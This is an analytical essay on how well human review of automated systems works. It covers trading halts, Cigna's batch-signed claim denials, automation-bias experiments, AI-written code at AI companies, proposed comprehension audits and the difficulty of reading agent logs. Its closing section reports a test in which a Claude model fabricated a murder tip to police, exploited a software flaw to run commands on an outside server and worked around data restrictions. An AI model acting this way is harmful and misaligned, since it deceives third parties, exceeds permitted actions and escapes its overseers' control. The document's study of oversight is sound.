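Trading pauses can also cause problems. On 24 August 2015, American exchanges paused trading nearly 1,300 times in 471 shares and funds. Traders price many funds from the shares in them, which is difficult when some of those shares are not trading. In January 2016, China introduced a rule that paused trading across the market after a 5 percent fall and closed the market after a 7 percent fall. The two levels were so close that investors apparently rushed to sell before the market closed. On the fourth trading day, the market closed within half an hour of opening, and China then abandoned the rule.

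American market-wide halts have worked as planned, at least mechanically. They stopped trading four times in March 2020, as the pandemic spread. On 16 March the S&P 500 fell 7 percent at the opening, which triggered a 15-minute halt. This gave investors time to think, but many still wanted to sell, and the index finished the day 12 percent lower.

In April 2025 new American tariffs caused another sell-off. *Monthly Market Metrics and Trends* (2025), from the securities industry trade association SIFMA, puts the S&P 500's fall at 11.5 percent by 8 April. The losses were spread over several days, so none reached the 7 percent needed for a halt. Free Malaysia Today's *Trading halts in focus as tariff tensions spark market swings* (2025) reports that a circuit breaker did briefly suspend Japanese index futures on 7 April. BMLL's *The Trump Effect* counts more than 80,000 pauses in individual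 shares worldwide that day, compared with fewer than 1,000 in January. The S&P 500 ended the month only 1.9 percent down. President Trump's suspension of many of the tariffs on 9 April explains the recovery better than the pauses do.

South Korea's exchange stops trading for 20 minutes when the main KOSPI index falls more than 8 percent. The Korea Times' *Bourse operator issues circuit breaker for KOSPI on sharp fall* (2026) reports the eighth halt of 2026 on 29 July, and The Korea Herald's *Trading of KOSPI stocks suspended amid tech sell-off* (2026) reports the tenth on 6 November, three minutes after the market opened. Investors were worried about spending on AI in July and about delays to American data centers in November.

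Nothing had malfunctioned on either day, so there was no fault to find during the 20 minutes. The halts show that a machine can reliably apply a limit. Nobody knows whether they made the falls smaller, because nobody can observe the same days without them. Ten halts in a year may mean that the limit is too tight for such a volatile market or that the market badly needed the pauses, and people have to judge which.

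### What a limit needs

Trading is unusually well suited to this kind of oversight. Prices, positions and order counts are already numbers, so a machine can compare them with a limit before a trade goes through. Stopping is also fairly safe, because an investor who cannot sell for 15 minutes still owns the shares, and exchanges can cancel some obviously mistaken trades afterwards. By contrast, a nuclear reactor's core still needs cooling after an automatic shutdown, as it did at Three Mile Island. Ambulance dispatch cannot pause for 15 minutes, so it needs a slower method that staff can switch to and have practiced using.

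Many other systems have no number that people can watch for signs of a fault. A program that screens job applicants could reject the wrong people all year while rejecting the same share of applicants as before. An employer could cap the number of rejections per day, but the cap would catch only faults that raised that number. To find other faults, someone has to read individual applications and decide whether the program was right.

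## Insurance claims denied in batches with a doctor's signature

Having a person decide every case is no protection if that person doesn't look at the cases. Over two months in 2022, doctors at Cigna, one of the largest American health insurers, denied more than 300,000 claims, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. The investigative news organization ProPublica published these figures with The Capitol Forum in March 2023, drawing on internal documents and interviews with former staff.

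### How PxDx worked

When American doctors bill an insurer, they enter one code for the procedure and another for the diagnosis. Cigna's PxDx system (short for "procedure to diagnosis") compares the two. For certain tests and treatments, Cigna lists the diagnoses that justify each one. If the patient's diagnosis is on the list, the software pays the claim. If it isn't, the claim goes to a medical director, a doctor Cigna employs to review claims.

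Many states require a doctor to review a claim before an insurer refuses it on medical grounds, and regulators expect that doctor to examine the patient's records. Former employees told ProPublica that Cigna's medical directors saw no records and signed the refusals in batches. One former Cigna doctor said signing 50 took about ten seconds. Alan Muney, the former pediatrician whose team built the system Cigna used, also said that no doctor or nurse reviewed these claims.

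Before PxDx, refusing a claim could cost Cigna a few hundred dollars in processing, about as much as many of the tests themselves, so it was cheaper to pay. PxDx made refusals almost free. In 2014, Cigna considered adding a test for nerve damage to the PxDx list. It estimated that it would refuse more than 17,800 claims a year that it had been paying, saving about $2.4 million, or $135 per refusal, and it added the test. In another document, Cigna estimated that only 5 percent of people would appeal a PxDx refusal.

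Nick van Terheyden, a physician, had bone pain. His doctor suspected a vitamin D deficiency, and a blood test confirmed it. Cigna refused to pay the $350 bill, saying the test was "not medically necessary". When he appealed, a second Cigna doctor upheld the refusal because his records showed no earlier deficiency, although doctors use the test to find one. An independent reviewer overruled Cigna seven months after the blood test.

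### Cigna's reply

Cigna published a reply with eight points:

- PxDx speeds up payment for common, cheap procedures. A doctor can resubmit a refused claim with a corrected code, or appeal.
- The review happens after treatment, so it never denies anyone care.
- It covers only about 50 procedures, such as chemical peels and vitamin D tests. More than 200 diagnosis codes justify a vitamin D test.
- The software automatically pays 94 percent of the claims it reviews, and PxDx refusals are less than 1 percent of all Cigna's claims.
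- Most patients pay nothing extra after a refusal, because providers in Cigna's network should not bill them.
- The software sorts codes and involves no algorithms, artificial intelligence or machine learning.
- Medicare and other insurers use similar processes, and Cigna goes further by having medical directors review the mismatches and discuss them with the treating doctor.
- The savings go to Cigna's clients, such as employers, and medical directors have no incentive to refuse claims.

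Cigna also said that each mismatched claim gets an individual review and that doctors receive at most 50 at a time, according to Becker's *Cigna hits back on ProPublica report 'riddled with factual errors'*. In a later court filing, *Joint Scheduling Report Pursuant to Rule 26(f)* (2025), Cigna called the 1.2-second figure inaccurate and said its doctors looked at the procedure, diagnosis code, coverage policy and other basic information before approving a denial.

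Some of this is persuasive. If the 300,000 refusals were the 6 percent of claims that the software did not pay, PxDx processed about 5 million claims in those two months, and most doctors were paid without delay. But the 94 percent figure doesn't show that the other 6 percent deserved refusal. The statement about algorithms is hard to accept in the ordinary sense of the word, since a fixed procedure for matching codes is an algorithm, though it involves no machine learning. ProPublica reports that Medicare's automatic system rejects miscoded claims but does not reject claims on medical grounds.

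The dispute over the 1.2 seconds matters less because ProPublica also saw a scorecard showing that one medical director denied 121,000 claims in the first two months of 2022. Even if she worked full time and did nothing else, she had about ten seconds for each claim.

### What makes a review nominal

Reviewing 300,000 claims at five minutes each takes 25,000 hours. A full-time employee works about 333 hours in two months, so Cigna would have needed 75 doctors. At 1.2 seconds each, which is enough time to read five words at the average reading speed, one doctor could finish the same claims in 100 hours, or two and a half weeks of full-time work.

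The review was nominal because the doctors had neither the time nor the information to change the result. PxDx was simple enough to be well inside Michie's human window, since anyone can look up a code in a list. But a doctor who did so would only have confirmed that the software had compared the codes correctly. Whether a patient with bone pain needed a blood test depends on the patient's records, so extra time would have been of little use without them.

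The doctors also had little reason to disagree. They presumably had the authority to approve a claim, but doing so would have meant finding the records and falling behind. Each month, they received a scorecard showing how many PxDx cases they had handled. A scorecard like this encourages speed, even if Cigna is right that it did not reward denials.

Cigna's best defense is that its coverage policy had already settled the medical question, so no one needed to open the file. That would justify denying the claims automatically, but then the doctor's signature would serve only to meet a legal requirement.

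An insurer can test whether its reviews are nominal by planting some wrongly refused claims in the batches and counting how many the doctors catch. This is better than counting how often they overrule the software, because a low number could also mean that the software is accurate. The success rate of appeals is a poor measure too, because people with strong cases are more likely to appeal, so the share of all refusals that were wrong could be much lower. Axios' *AI lawsuits spread to health* (2023) reports that Cathy McMorris Rodgers, who chaired the House committee responsible for health insurance, took the high success rate as a sign that patients were paying for care when they shouldn't have been, and she may have been right.

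### The lawsuits and the new state laws

Patients sued Cigna in California in July 2023. Bloomberg Government's *Cigna Automated Claims Denial Lawsuit Gets Court's Go-Ahead* (2025) reports that Judge Dale Drozd let part of the case proceed in March 2025. He dismissed the claim for unpaid benefits, by Cigna's account because the patients could not point to anything in their plans that required coverage or prohibited a system like PxDx. He also dismissed three of the six plaintiffs, including the one the case is named after, because they lacked standing to claim that PxDx had denied their treatment. The surviving claims are that Cigna failed in its duty to act in its members' interests and broke California's unfair competition law.

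No court has decided whether PxDx was lawful. By August 2026 two plaintiffs remained, and Cigna had handed over nearly 2.1 million pages of documents, according to *Joint Stipulation and [Proposed] Order to Extend Deadlines* (2026). The two sides proposed a March 2027 end to arguments about whether the case can cover other patients, and the court had set the trial for November 2027. A similar case against Cigna is under way in Connecticut. Patients have also sued the insurers UnitedHealth and Humana over their use of AI in private Medicare plans.

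States have moved faster. California passed a law in 2024 that requires a qualified clinician to review decisions about medical necessity. The Kansas Legislative Research Department's *Artificial Intelligence Use in Health Insurance* (2026) lists four more states that restricted denials by AI in 2025. One was Arizona, whose law took effect in July 2026 and requires a licensed physician to carry out an "individual review" and use "independent medical judgment", as quoted by Fox News.

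*7 AI health insurance state laws passed in 2026* (Becker's, 2026) lists laws passed in Alabama, Colorado, Georgia, Illinois, Iowa, Utah and Washington. Some are already in force, and others start in 2027 or 2028. *CT announces AI regulations for state employee health plans* (Golvala, 2026) reports that Connecticut also announced rules in September 2026 on insurers' use of AI in its state employees' health plans.

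Several of these laws might not have stopped PxDx. Alabama and Georgia, for example, prohibit coverage decisions based solely on AI, but a doctor signed every PxDx denial. Washington's law covers prior authorization, in which an insurer decides before treatment, but PxDx is used afterwards. Arizona's and Utah's wording is stronger because it requires independent judgment. But a doctor can't exercise judgment in ten seconds, so regulators also need to know how many cases each reviewer handles.

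Federal law also limits the states. It usually shields private employers' self-insured health plans from state insurance laws, though it requires "full and fair" reviews, according to *Federal vs. state AI rules* from Becker's. KFF's *Regulation of AI in Prior Authorization and Claims Review* (2026) describes a Trump administration proposal for a national AI policy that would override many state laws. The National Health Law Program's *Federal AI Policy Threatens Prior Authorization Reform* says an executive order alone cannot override them.

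### Do reviewers with enough time catch errors?

More doctors and open files would have made proper review possible, but people with enough time and information still often accept bad advice from a machine. This automation bias can lead people to miss a problem because the machine didn't report it, or to follow a recommendation that other evidence contradicts. In a flight simulation that Linda Skitka and colleagues published in 1999, students with an automated aid noticed 59 percent of the events it failed to report, while students without the aid noticed 97 percent of the same events. When the aid gave advice that the instruments contradicted, students followed it about 65 percent of the time.

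In 2019, Ben Green and Yiling Chen studied this question using predictions about criminal defendants. They asked 554 online workers to read short profiles of 25 defendants each and estimate the risk that each defendant would be arrested again or miss a court date. Those who saw a computer's risk score still predicted less accurately than the score alone, and could not judge how accurate they or the score had been. The score also raised their estimates more for Black defendants than for white ones. The study is now mainly of historical interest, because the workers were not judges and the score was far simpler than current AI systems.

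The European Commission's Joint Research Centre later asked about 1,400 professionals in recruitment or banking in Italy and Germany to choose job or loan applicants with the help of AI recommendations. Some received advice from a system that discriminated by gender, and others from a system designed to be fair. The two groups followed the advice equally often, so their oversight did not prevent the discrimination. In interviews, participants said they put their company's interests ahead of fairness and needed guidance on when to overrule the system.

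That result is less surprising than it sounds, because a single recommendation to hire a man instead of a woman is no evidence of bias. Bias shows up only in the pattern of many recommendations, which an auditor with all the records can detect but a reviewer who sees a few cases can't. However, people can miss even fairly obvious patterns. In a 2025 experiment by Kyra Wilson and colleagues, 528 people screened résumés with simulated AI advice. Without the advice, they chose applicants of different races at equal rates. When the advice strongly favored one race, they chose that race's applicants up to 90 percent of the time.

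Error rates are clearer in medicine, because researchers can usually establish the right answer. Thomas Dratsch and colleagues (2023) had 27 radiologists rate mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI system. The first ten suggestions were correct, but 12 of the next 40 were deliberately wrong.

| Radiologists | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when it was wrong |
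|---|---|---|
| 11 with little experience | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| 11 with moderate experience | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| 5 with a lot of experience | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience helped, but even the best group got fewer than half of the misleading cases right. Training in AI doesn't fully solve the problem either. In a 2025 trial in Pakistan, Ihsan Qazi and colleagues gave ChatGPT's advice on six cases to 44 doctors who had all taken 20 hours of training on using such systems. Half the doctors received advice with deliberate errors in three cases. That half scored 73 percent on average, compared with 85 percent for the doctors whose advice was correct.

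In these experiments, the researchers made the machine wrong far more often than a good system would be. Accepting a good system's advice can be sensible. Suppose a system is right 95 percent of the time and a reviewer working alone is right 85 percent. If she can't tell which answers are wrong, she does best to accept them all, but then she catches no errors. Michelle Vaccaro and colleagues' 2024 analysis of 106 experiments fits this reasoning. On average, people working with AI did worse than the better of the two alone. Working together tended to help when the people were better at the task than the AI.

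### Judging the case before seeing the machine's answer

A reviewer who sees the machine's answer first may look for reasons to agree with it. Ghanem (2026), in *Builder, Defender, Breaker*, a paper on software security, gives a formula that shows why this matters:

share of all cases that end with an undetected error = *E*[*b*] × *E*[*t*] + Cov(*b*, *t*)

For each case, *b* is the chance that the machine makes an error and *t* is the chance that the reviewer misses it. *E* means the average over all cases. The covariance, Cov, is positive if the machine and the reviewer tend to fail on the same cases.

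For example, half the claims might be easy, with the machine wrong on 2 percent of them and the reviewer missing 10 percent of its errors. On the other half, the machine is wrong 18 percent of the time and the reviewer misses half the errors. Overall, 4.6 percent of claims end up wrong, compared with the 3 percent predicted by multiplying the average error rate of 10 percent by the average miss rate of 30 percent. Ghanem points out that people who read the machine's verdict before forming their own are no longer independent of it, which can increase the overlap between their errors and the machine's.

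The obvious remedy is to have reviewers record their own judgment before they see the machine's advice. Zana Buçinca and colleagues (2021) tested this and two other ways of slowing people down, such as making them wait for the advice. The 199 participants had to choose healthier ingredients for meals. People accepted wrong advice less often with these methods than when they were just shown the advice and an explanation, but they liked the most effective methods least. The apartment-price experiments are also consistent with this remedy, because people who wrote down their own estimates before they knew about the model did not show the usual disadvantage of seeing inside it.

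However, people who commit to an answer early may reject good advice. In a 2022 study by Riccardo Fogliato and colleagues, 19 veterinary radiologists read X-rays with an AI system's help. Those who first recorded a provisional answer were less likely to agree with the AI, whether or not it was right. They were also less likely to ask for a colleague's opinion when they disagreed with the AI.

This method also saves no labor, because someone has to judge each case from scratch. For Cigna, that would again mean 75 doctors. Using it on a random sample would take less work. One doctor could judge 1,000 refused claims at five minutes each in about two weeks, with the patients' files but without seeing PxDx's verdict. If 5 percent of the refusals were wrong, the estimate from the sample would be accurate to within about 1.4 percentage points. This wouldn't correct the other 299,000 claims, but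 the insurer would know whether to review them.

### Should the law rely on human review?

In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), Green examined 41 policies and argued that most rely on people to do something the evidence suggests they cannot do. Worse, he wrote, such policies make flawed systems look acceptable. An agency can justify adopting a dubious algorithm because a person will have the final say, then blame that person when the algorithm goes wrong. Cigna is a company, not a government agency, but its refusal letters illustrate the point, because a doctor's signature implied to patients that someone with medical training had considered their case.

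Green would replace these policies with what he calls institutional oversight. Before adopting an algorithm, an agency would have to justify using one at all and show evidence that the planned human review works. The public could then examine and approve the plan.

The best evidence that human review can work comes from a child-protection hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania. Staff there used a risk score to help decide which reports of abuse or neglect to investigate, and a technical fault made some of the scores wrong. Maria De-Arteaga and colleagues found in 2020 that the staff were less likely to follow the system's recommendation when the score was wrong, even though they did not know about the fault. They had other information about the families, including what the caller had told them, which probably explains why they did better than many people in experiments.

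Sarah Sterz and colleagues (2024) argue that effective reviewers need enough power over the outcome, access to the relevant facts, self-control, and intentions that suit the role. Cigna's doctors lacked access to the facts. Rebecca Crootof and colleagues (2023) add that a person in the loop can serve purposes other than correcting errors, such as treating people with dignity or taking responsibility for the decision. These purposes also require more than 1.2 seconds of a doctor's attention.

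Green and these defenders disagree more about who must prove that a particular arrangement provides good review than about what good review requires. I think Green is right that an organization that relies on human review should have to test it before using it to justify a system, a requirement any regulator could adopt.

### When the system writes the file

Police forces now use AI in a way that may make even well-designed review ineffective. *Why Public Service AI Governance Frameworks Risk Failing* (Relins and Birks, 2026) contrasts older police tools with general-purpose language models. An older tool does one defined task, such as estimating whether two photographs show the same face. Its error rate can be measured, and an officer can look at the photographs to check the result. A language model can summarize a witness statement or help decide which reports about vulnerable people are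 urgent. It does the analysis that officers would otherwise do themselves to reach a judgment.

Relins and Birks argue that such work has no settled standard of correctness. A summary can mislead even when every sentence in it is true, because the model left out a detail or gave it too little weight. If an officer asks for reasons, the model can generate fluent ones that only look like an explanation. Relins and Birks recommend that police forces stop using these models in operations until there is adequate evidence that they are safe, and that an independent national body produce that evidence.

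Their paper is an argument, not an experiment on police officers, and it probably overstates how hard accuracy is to measure. Someone could compare a sample of summaries with the full statements and count the omissions that would have changed a decision. Still, the paper describes a problem that Cigna's doctors did not have. They could have checked a refusal against a patient file that PxDx had not written, whereas an officer who receives only a summary has to go back to the statement to check it. At average reading speed, a 300-word summary takes just over a minute and a 9,000-word interview transcript takes 38 minutes, so an officer who checks the summary properly loses the time it was meant to save.

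## Code and research written by AI inside AI companies

AI companies now use AI to write most of their own software, including the programs that train and test the next models. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that by May 2026 Claude was writing more than 80 percent of the code added to the company's codebase, up from a few percent before February 2025. The typical engineer there was adding eight times as many lines a day as in 2024.

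Anthropic thinks the eightfold rise almost certainly overstates the productivity gain, because it is measured in lines of code, regardless of quality. But line count is the right measure for people who have to review the code. An engineer who used to spend an hour a day reading colleagues' code would now need eight hours to read their output with the same care. Anthropic warned that human review would slow AI development if people could not read code as fast as Claude writes it, and said this had already begun to happen inside the company.

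*Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield, 2026) reports similar figures for other companies, with AI writing about 80 percent of OpenAI's code and 75 percent of new code at Google, where engineers still approve it. By August 2026, Claude also led 26 percent of Anthropic's research and development work. Claude leads a task when it completes most of it from a general request while a person supervises, corrects its course and approves the result. A person can do this without understanding the result, so some of this review may be nominal.

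Some staff say they now read little of the code. Daniel Selsam, a researcher at OpenAI, wrote, "I myself barely look at raw code anymore." A colleague who posts as roon recalled that "even 1-1.5 [model] generations ago people were reading the code". An Anthropic employee said that on days when everything breaks, "I have no idea what I've been up to anymore". These remarks come from three people, and Selsam's was part of a statement about the risks of AI, so they don't show how common the problem is.

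### Fewer comments on each line

Bodkin and colleagues took their numbers from 2,135 public AI projects from 224 organizations on GitHub, a site where programmers share code. A programmer there proposes a change, and others can comment on individual lines before the project accepts it. They compared the first three months of 2024, before coding agents were common, with October 2025 to June 2026.

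The researchers recognized AI-written changes by traces that some tools leave, such as a signature. They found traces in 17 percent of the changes proposed in the last quarter, but many tools leave none, so the real share is higher. Four results bear on human review:

- The median regular contributor submitted 2.8 times as much code as in early 2024.
- Someone other than the author reviewed about 80 percent of changes without AI traces, much the same as before. The rate for changes with traces was typically 8 points lower, but this gap disappeared when the researchers weighted projects by their number of contributors.
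- In the changes that people did review, comments per thousand lines fell from about 4 to 1.8 where there was no trace of AI, and to 1.4 where there was.
- A few accounts each got 300 or more changes accepted in a quarter. People had reviewed about half of these accounts' changes in early 2024 but reviewed fewer than 30 percent by the end, while the accounts' share of all accepted changes tripled to 15 percent.

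If code per contributor rose to 2.8 times its old level and comments per line fell to between 36 and 46 percent of theirs, each contributor's code drew as many comments as before, or slightly more. The calculation is rough because the figures come from different groups of programmers, but it suggests that reviewers are spreading the same effort over more code.

Fewer comments don't always mean less attention, because automatic tools now catch small mistakes that people used to point out, and a reviewer may read a change carefully and find nothing to say. Bodkin and colleagues call the decline only "suggestive" of reduced attention. They are more confident about the general danger that the volume of AI output will overwhelm human oversight long before the output becomes too difficult for experts. This is plausible for code, because Anthropic's staff mainly lack the time to review it. Many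 of them, though not all, consider Claude's code about as good as their own, and they judge quality partly by whether another engineer can understand the code and build on it.

Checking research takes more than reading it, because someone may have to repeat the experiment. *Autonomous Research Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues, 2026) examined 24 systems that carry out research automatically. The developers of 83 percent of the systems had released their code, but only 38 percent had released the random seeds or step-by-step records needed to reproduce a run.

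### An oral exam for developers

Bodkin and colleagues propose that AI companies test whether anyone understands the work before they build on it. Their *comprehension audit* resembles a thesis defense. It examines the people responsible for a "contribution", such as an experiment, a new dataset or a change in how a model is trained, however much of it AI produced. The audit has six steps:

1. Auditors, preferably from outside the company, spend about two weeks learning its systems. They need as much technical expertise as the people they will examine.
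2. They choose some contributions at random and others because of a warning sign, such as a team that triples its output while its review comments dwindle.
3. They study the code, the experiments and the records without telling the team.
4. They call in the people who directed the work and accepted its results, leaving them too little time to learn it from scratch.
5. For about 90 minutes, those people explain what they built, why they built it that way and how it can fail. They may use AI to find and display files, but not to answer questions.
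6. The auditors grade the team's understanding as a pass, a conditional pass or a failure.

No one person has to know everything, but for each important question, at least one team member must have an adequate answer. How deep the answer must go depends on the subject.

| Depth | Subject | What the team must show |
|---|---|---|
| Deep understanding | The design, how the code behaves, and how the team reached its decisions | They can explain and defend the details, including unusual cases |
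| Familiarity | The main findings and the analysis of results | They know where the results came from and have considered them with care |
| Limited | Why a trained model behaves as it does | Nothing beyond what the field as a whole understands |

Without the bottom row, every team would fail, since nobody can fully explain what happens inside a large neural network.

After a failure, the team stops developing the contribution, and the company pauses the release of every system that depends on it, even for internal use. The pause ends when the team shows in a follow-up that it has filled the gap. If a unit fails repeatedly, the company suspends the unit's permission to release anything, withdraws the affected releases and adds safeguards. A team can appeal to a review board, but the pause stays in force during the appeal. The company may not punish individuals for a failure, which gives them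 less reason to bluff.

In an invented example, a team's program trains many versions of a model, scores them and automatically passes on the best one. The team's leader explains the design well, but when an auditor asks what happens if a training run stops early, the leader wrongly says that the program leaves that run out of the ranking. The code fills in the missing scores with the median of the completed runs, so an unfinished version could win, and nobody in the room knows whether one has. The team fails even though someone had reviewed every change to the code.

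In another invented case, an engineer passes the audit despite a flawed analysis, because they can explain what was done and admit that one step was unjustified. A pass therefore doesn't mean the work is correct. The audit is almost the reverse of the Lean check on the Riemann proof, which established that the proof was correct even though nobody could explain all of it.

### Cost, cramming and competitors

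If a fraction *f* of a company's contributions would fail, the chance that *n* random audits find at least one failure is

1 − (1 − *f*)ⁿ

If the failure rate is 25 percent, 17 audits have a 99 percent chance of finding at least one failure. If the rate is 5 percent, it takes 45 audits to have a 90 percent chance. That many audits is manageable, but auditors can't infer much about the failure rate from a single failure. One failure in 17 audits is consistent with a true rate anywhere from under 1 percent to almost 29 percent.

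Bodkin and colleagues estimate that a pilot with 22 audits would take about 1,000 hours of the auditors' time and 150 hours of the company's, or only about seven hours of staff time per audit, not counting setup. Staff would need more time than that to understand work that they now approve unread. If the audits succeed, the company will lose some of the speed that it gained from AI.

Contributors might cram before an audit, or recite answers that an AI system wrote for them. Short notice and follow-up questions make both harder, and auditors look for records made during the work. Cramming would at least leave someone who understands the contribution, but only for the few contributions that auditors choose.

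It is less clear how to tell whether the exam works. Bodkin and colleagues acknowledge that if a pilot found no gaps, the staff might understand everything or the auditors might be bad at finding gaps. Auditors could test themselves by also examining a few volunteers who had crammed for a project they never worked on, much as an insurer could plant wrongly refused claims among a doctor's cases.

Competition is the most serious obstacle. A company that pauses a release after a failed audit loses time to rivals that don't hold audits. Anthropic and OpenAI have committed to giving outside evaluators access similar to an employee's, but neither has agreed to let them test what its staff understand. Qualified auditors are also scarce, and because few companies hire them, an auditor may depend on one company for income and so have a reason to be lenient. Bodkin and colleagues want the law to eventually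 require audits, and they consider outside auditors whom the company cannot choose a strong protection. That seems necessary for the pauses to be effective. Their pilot would have no binding pauses, so it could test the exam but not whether a company would stop a release.

### What people miss in an agent's log

Many agents keep a log of their steps, and reading it might be an easier way to supervise them. Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, which reports three studies, each with 12 employees of a large technology company. The agent browsed the web, and the participants judged whether it had done its task correctly.

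In the first study, one task was to work out how much a family would save with annual passes to the Seattle Aquarium. Ten of the 12 completed attempts gave a wrong answer. In six of them, the agent could not find the child's ticket price and estimated it. Three people noticed this, but none got the correct answer. Participants found the log long and repetitive, and several looked mainly at the final result.

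The researchers then tried shorter displays. People recognized 39 percent of wrong answers when shown a flowchart of the agent's steps, and 65 percent when shown a list of what the task required and what the agent had assumed. The tasks differed between displays, which may explain part of the gap. People who accepted wrong answers often said that the agent's steps looked reasonable, but reasonable steps can still be carried out incorrectly.

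For the last study, the researchers linked the list of requirements and assumptions to the full log and compared this display with the original.

| Measure | Original log | New display |
|---|---|---|
| Correct judgments | 73% | 77% |
| Average time to reject a wrong answer | 271 seconds | 230 seconds |
| Confidence when accepting a wrong answer (1 to 7) | 3.6 | 4.8 |

The difference in accuracy was too small to be meaningful. People found errors faster, but they also became more confident in the answers they had wrongly accepted. The green ticks beside the requirements may be part of the reason. They repeated the agent's own account, so a requirement got a tick even if the agent had wrongly reported meeting it.

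These studies were small and used everyday web tasks, so the percentages may not apply to engineers who review code. The growth in false confidence is still a warning to companies that judge a display by how quickly people finish or how much they like it.

### Do supervisors lose the skills they need?

Programmers who rely on AI may also learn less of what they need to judge its work. In randomized experiments published in January 2026, Judy Hanwen Shen and Alex Tamkin had 52 mostly junior programmers learn an unfamiliar library, a collection of ready-made code. Those who could use an AI assistant scored 50 percent on a quiz afterwards, compared with 67 percent for those without one. The gap was largest on debugging, or working out why code fails. Bodkin and colleagues point out that the assistant did not make people significantly faster on average.

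People who asked the assistant for explanations tended to learn more than those who had it write the code. The quiz followed a single short session, so it measured what people had failed to learn and can't show that experienced programmers lose skills they already have. Failing to learn is still a problem for a company that expects today's junior programmers to review AI's work in a few years.

Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) argue more broadly in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* that "oversight degrades the overseer." Agents ask for approval so often that people stop reading the requests. People also get out of practice and lose track of what the agent is doing, which leaves them as badly prepared to step in as the plant operators Bainbridge described.

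Mitchell and colleagues add a danger that the plants Bainbridge described did not have. Companies often use people's approval to train and evaluate AI systems. If tired supervisors approve whatever sounds confident and is easy to skim, training can reward agents for writing that way, even if nobody intends it, and the next supervisor will find it harder still to stay critical. Mitchell and colleagues present this loop as a possibility and have not measured it.

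Their evidence for the rest is mixed. Some of it comes from other activities, such as writing essays with AI, and some from programmers' own accounts of boredom. They also cite a study in which experienced developers trusted an agent's plan as a guide to what it would do and assumed that code was correct if it passed its tests. The study shows people taking shortcuts, but they might always have taken them. A study that tested supervisors of agents regularly over a year or more would be much better evidence of decline.

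One objection is that people will adapt to AI agents, as they did to search engines. Mitchell and colleagues reply that a search engine only returns pages for a person to judge, while an agent takes actions that the person is expected to authorize. This difference makes adapting harder, though not impossible.

Many of their remedies are easy enough to try without waiting for better evidence. Supervisors could regularly do some of the work without AI, take breaks and rotate between tasks. A company could plant known errors to see who catches them, or watch for reviews that get shorter while the approval rate stays the same. Mitchell and colleagues admit that such monitoring is workplace surveillance that managers could misuse. They also recommend dropping targets that reward volume, and Cigna's monthly scorecards would support that advice.

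### Checking contracts instead of code

*Superintelligent Software Engineering* (Gholinejad, 2026) starts from the same shortage of reviewers but proposes that people stop reading most of the code. They would instead approve the decisions and contracts that the code must follow, and machines would check every change against these. A decision might record why a program stops retrying after a certain number of failures. A contract might state which team controls a piece of data and what units it is in. These records are short, change slowly and are far fewer than the changes to the code.

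Gholinejad supports this with a simple model of changes that rest on outdated information. Suppose agents make *r* changes a week and each relies on *k* recorded facts, any of which is out of date with probability *s*. People review a fraction *ρ* of the changes and catch a problem with probability *d*. The number of changes per week that rest on an outdated fact and get past review is

*r* × [1 − (1 − *s*)ᵏ] × (1 − *ρd*)

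Suppose that people can review 100 code changes a week and catch 80 percent of the problems in the changes they review. Each change relies on five facts, 5 percent of facts are out of date, and a change has a problem if any of its facts is out of date. If AI agents make 100 changes a week, about 4.5 problems slip through. If they make 800, people can review only one in eight, and about 163 slip through, 36 times as many. An automatic check that covered all 800 changes and caught 90 percent of the problems would miss about 18.

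These values only illustrate the model, and a change that rests on an outdated fact may still turn out to be right. The main difficulty is the assumption that the automatic check catches 90 percent. Gholinejad has built a similar system but reports no measurements of its performance. In the current version, the AI agent itself reviews changes against the records, so anyone who relies on that review is trusting another AI judgment.

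The records also need upkeep. Gholinejad looked at 452 of the most popular projects on GitHub and found that about half had a file of instructions for coding agents. Among the files that mentioned locations within their project, the median share of locations that did not match anything there was between 9.5 and 22 percent.

Some evidence supports the idea that people can contribute without reading code. Anthropic found that people's success with its coding agent depended on how well they understood the problem, not on whether they had trained as programmers. However, a program can do what its user wanted and still contain a fault the user never thought to look for.

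Checking the contract is enough if people can write down everything that matters, a reliable program can test it, and the record is up to date. Proof assistants come closest to this, since people could inspect about twenty lines of the Riemann release and leave 17 million to the checkers. It can also work for ordinary software. For example, a short test can confirm that a sorting program returns the same items in the right order every time it runs. In one of Anthropic's regular tests, Claude rewrites a small training program to run as fast as possible while passing fixed correctness checks. Claude Mythos Preview made it about 52 times faster, and people can measure that speed without reading the new code.

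Contracts are not enough when people can't state precisely what they want or forget a case. In the invented audit, nobody had written a rule about runs that stop early. A real example is an experiment Anthropic published in April 2026, in which Claude agents worked on how a weak model could supervise a stronger one. On a scale that people had designed, the agents achieved 97 percent of the possible improvement, while two human researchers achieved 23 percent. But the score did not cover full-scale models, and the agents' method did not transfer cleanly to them.

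A company could therefore combine the two proposals, using contracts for routine software and reserving comprehension audits for work that no short contract can cover, such as decisions about how to train a model and whether it is safe to release.

### A false murder tip that went unread for ten weeks

In July 2026, an instruction that left out one case led Claude to send false information to the police. Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports that Claude Haiku 4.5 was inventing and carrying out tasks on randomly selected webpages as part of a test. On 18 July it reached a Philadelphia police page about an unsolved murder and submitted a tip through the form. It wrote that it recalled seeing someone near the scene who matched the description, but it had seen nobody, and the page contained no description.

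Anthropic had told its Claude model never to log in, create accounts, enter personal data, buy anything or submit anything destructive. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026), these instructions did not forbid submitting forms. A person could read the list in seconds and approve it without noticing the gap.

Nobody at Anthropic knew about the tip for 72 days. The company found it in its test logs on 28 September, according to Novaknown's *Claude Was Told Not to Submit Anything Destructive* (2026), and disclosed it on 9 October. The police, whose system had marked the tip as spam, called the delay "unacceptable". The message was only a few sentences long, and anyone at Anthropic who read it would have seen that something was wrong, so the only obstacle to catching it was the volume of logs.

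The tip was one of several cases in Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026). Claude had also exploited a software flaw to run commands on an outside server and worked around restrictions on data. Some of the websites involved belonged to American government agencies. Anthropic says the cases it has found had minimal real-world impact. In the case of the tip, this was partly luck, because a spam filter that nobody had set up to supervise Claude kept the tip from investigators.

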